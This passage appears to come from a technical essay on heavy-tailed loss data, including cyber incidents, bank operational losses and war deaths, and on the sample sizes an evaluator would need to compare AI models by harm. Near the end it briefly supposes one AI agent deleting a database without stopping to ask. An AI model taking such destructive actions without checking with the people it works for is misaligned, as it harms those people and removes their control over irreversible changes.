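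| Money, malicious cyber incidents, SAS | since 2001 | Eling and colleagues | 67 | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| Money, negligent cyber incidents, SAS | since 2001 | Eling and colleagues | 43 | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | published 2004 | Moscadelli | varies | 0.7 to 1.2 (range of estimates) |
| Deaths per conflict | AD 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) |

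Every estimated tail index is well below 2, so if these tails are power laws, their variance is very likely infinite. This is least certain for asset management at banks, where Moscadelli estimated ξ at 0.85 from 107 losses in the tail. The standard error of ξ in a generalized Pareto fit is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so the interval for the tail index is about 0.8 to 2. Infinite means are more doubtful, because several of the intervals for monetary losses include 1. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), a study of cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie, concludes that the expected loss is finite.

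Chen and Wang list many other tail indices near or below 1, including 0.65 for detected corporate fraud and at most 1 for cost overruns in information technology projects. But they chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice, so the list isn't evidence of how common such tails are among losses in general.

### Uncertainty that the intervals leave out

The intervals are calculated for a fixed threshold, so they leave out uncertainty about where to set it. For accounts affected by malicious incidents, Eling and colleagues chose the threshold in four ways and got indices of 0.64, 0.82, 0.84 and 1.29. They preferred the estimate of 0.82, but its 95% interval, 0.70 to 0.95, excludes both 0.64 and 1.29.

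The intervals also assume a power law. Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, which has finite variance, fits recent hacks as well as a Pareto distribution with an upper limit does. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, an industry report, describes the losses in Advisen's database as neatly lognormal, although Eling and colleagues fitted infinite-mean tails to data from the same company. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain an infinite-mean model generated any real dataset.

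The lognormal is not much better for an evaluator. Advisen's malicious incidents have a lower quartile of $20,000, a median of $150,000 and an upper quartile of $1.11 million. The loss grows by a factor of about 7.5 from each quartile to the next, which matches a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of about 3. That distribution has a mean of about $13.5 million, not far from the observed mean of $17.8 million. Its standard deviation is finite but about 90 times its mean.

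Missing losses are another problem. Only 5,789 of the 111,253 incidents in Advisen's data have a known financial loss. If larger losses are more likely to become known, the tail looks heavier than it is. For example, if the true tail index is 1.5 and the chance that a loss becomes known grows like the square root of its size, the recorded losses have an index of 1.0, up to the size at which nearly all losses become known. A fixed minimum, such as the $100,000 that SAS requires, doesn't make a Pareto tail look heavier.

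Eling and colleagues compared incidents from before and after US states began requiring firms to disclose breaches. They found no strong evidence of selection bias, but their test covers only incidents involving personal data. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* raises the broader objection that nobody can ensure that the public databases behind most such studies are complete or representative. In the war data, Cirillo and Taleb removed up to 10% of the tail conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the estimated mean remained infinite in more than 99% of cases. Random removal does not test for records that are missing because of their size, though Cirillo and Taleb argue that historians are unlikely to have overlooked a war with a million deaths.

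### The objection that the world is finite

Real harm has a maximum, so its variance is finite and the theorems about infinite variance never strictly apply. Cirillo and Taleb make this argument for wars, which can't kill more people than are alive, and for banks, which can't lose more than they are worth. For a bank worth $10 billion, a loss of $15 billion is no worse than a loss of $10 billion.

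The limit depends on whose losses count. Cirillo and Taleb leave out any damage that spreads from the bank to others. An evaluator who capped an AI model's harm at the value of the company that deployed it would likewise leave out harm to everyone else. The limit for social harm is much higher because it includes that harm.

A limit that far away helps the evaluator little. In an example from Cirillo and Taleb, losses range from $100 to $100 million and follow a Pareto distribution with index 0.8 up to that cap. The true mean is about $5,940, but their test sample of 1,000 losses averaged only $3,516. A standard fit to the sample gave an index of 0.81, which would imply an infinite mean without the cap. Losses above $1 million account for 64% of the mean but occur only about once in 1,600 losses, so more than half of all samples of 1,000 contain none.

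This distribution has a variance of about 1.06 × 10¹¹ and a standard deviation of about $325,000. The next table applies the equal-sampling formula for median-of-means to such variances, with five models, a 5% tolerated error and a gap of 10% of the mean. The last column gives the requirement for the plain average under Bernstein's inequality.

| Cap on the loss | Mean | Standard deviation | Samples per model, median-of-means | Samples per model, plain average |
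|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2,100 | $20,000 | 5.4 million | 370,000 |
| $100 million | $5,900 | $325,000 | 180 million | 12 million |
| $10 billion | $15,500 | $5.2 million | 6.5 billion | 450 million |

Even if the averages were exactly normal, the middle row would require about 3 million samples per model. These figures assume that every use of the model causes a loss. If only one use in 1,000 does, all the sample sizes grow about a thousandfold. The mean rises sevenfold from the first row to the last, so an evaluator who doesn't know the cap also doesn't know how large the mean is.

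Cirillo and Taleb's treatment of war deaths shows the same thing with real data. They scaled each death toll to today's population and replaced the scaled toll Y with

L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the threshold for the tail and H is a world population of 7.2 billion. The formula barely changes ordinary values. It turns a toll of 73 million into 73.4 million, but it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fitted an unlimited tail to the transformed data and then converted the result back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths on this scale, the mean came out at 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million, with a standard deviation of 308 million.

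Both figures are finite. But a historian would need about 27,000 such conflicts to estimate that mean to within 10%, with 95% confidence and a normal approximation. Two thousand years of records contain only 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths. The objection is mathematically correct, and harm can't literally have an infinite mean, but the required sample sizes are still impractical.

### Severity data on AI incidents

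None of these studies estimates a tail index for harm caused by AI models. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, refers to a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk" and argues from theory instead. In his model, an AI system causes no loss while a fluctuating quantity, such as its computing resources, stays below a critical level. Above that level, the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large. Perrier concludes that the losses can have a Pareto-like tail.

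That conclusion depends on how the quantity fluctuates. In Perrier's main example, the size of the jump grows like the square root of the distance above the critical level. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance, so an exponentially distributed distance gives an exponentially distributed loss, which is light-tailed. Perrier's argument is an explanation of how heavy-tailed AI losses could arise, but it isn't evidence that they do.

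Based on the standard error of Hill's estimator, about 35 losses in the tail would be enough for a 95% interval that excludes 2 if the true index were 1.5. If the tail is 1% to 5% of the sample, that means 700 to 3,500 incidents with a known loss. If losses were known as rarely as in Advisen's data, the database would need roughly 13,000 to 67,000 incidents in total. A list that records only that an incident happened, or rates its severity on a short scale, cannot be used to estimate the index.

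Comparing two models takes more data. Pareto losses with a minimum of 1 have a mean of 3 if the tail index is 1.5 and 2.25 if it is 1.8. An evaluator would need about 230 tail losses from each model to tell these indices apart, or 4,700 to 23,000 incidents with a known loss. The evaluator would also need to know how often people used each model, because a popular model produces more incidents than an equally safe one with few users.

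Such data might arrive too late to be useful. In Advisen's records, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 before the incident entered the database. By then, a developer may well have replaced the model, and the losses may have changed, as the index for hacks did. Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026) note that extreme cyber losses at financial institutions have quadrupled since 2017.

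### From recorded losses to a difference between models

If an evaluator still assumes that AI harm has the same tail index as cyber losses, that index may describe the victims more than the cause. Maillart and Sornette explain their estimate of 0.7 by the sizes of the organizations that lost data. The number of organizations above size S falls roughly like 1/S, and the largest losses at an organization of size S grow like S^1.3. A loss of V records therefore requires an organization of size at least about V^0.77, and the share of organizations that large falls like 1/V^0.77. The resulting index of 0.77 is close to the observed 0.7, and the derivation uses no information about who attacked or how.

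If two AI models serve the same organizations and their failures are equally likely to affect large and small ones, the losses from both may have this tail. The models then differ only in how often they fail, and the one that fails less often has the lower mean harm, provided the mean is finite. The evaluator can therefore count failures and ignore their size. In the earlier example, with failure rates of 1% and 2% and 2,000 outputs per model, counting picks the wrong model only about once in 200 comparisons. Averaging the losses would add noise because their sizes vary. If the losses were Pareto with a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, about one sample in 25 from the safer model would contain a loss above 60, which would often be enough to make that model look worse.

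Pairing can help for a similar reason. If both models approve the same fraudulent payment, the loss, however large, cancels in the difference between their scores. The difference can then have a much lighter tail than either model's losses.

But the models may also differ in the part of the tail that can't be seen in the records. One agent may stop and ask before it deletes a database, while another doesn't. This difference would be hidden in pooled records, because the source with the heaviest tail determines the tail index of the combined losses. An index of 0.9 for all incidents could come from one model whose losses never exceed $10,000 and another whose losses have no practical limit.
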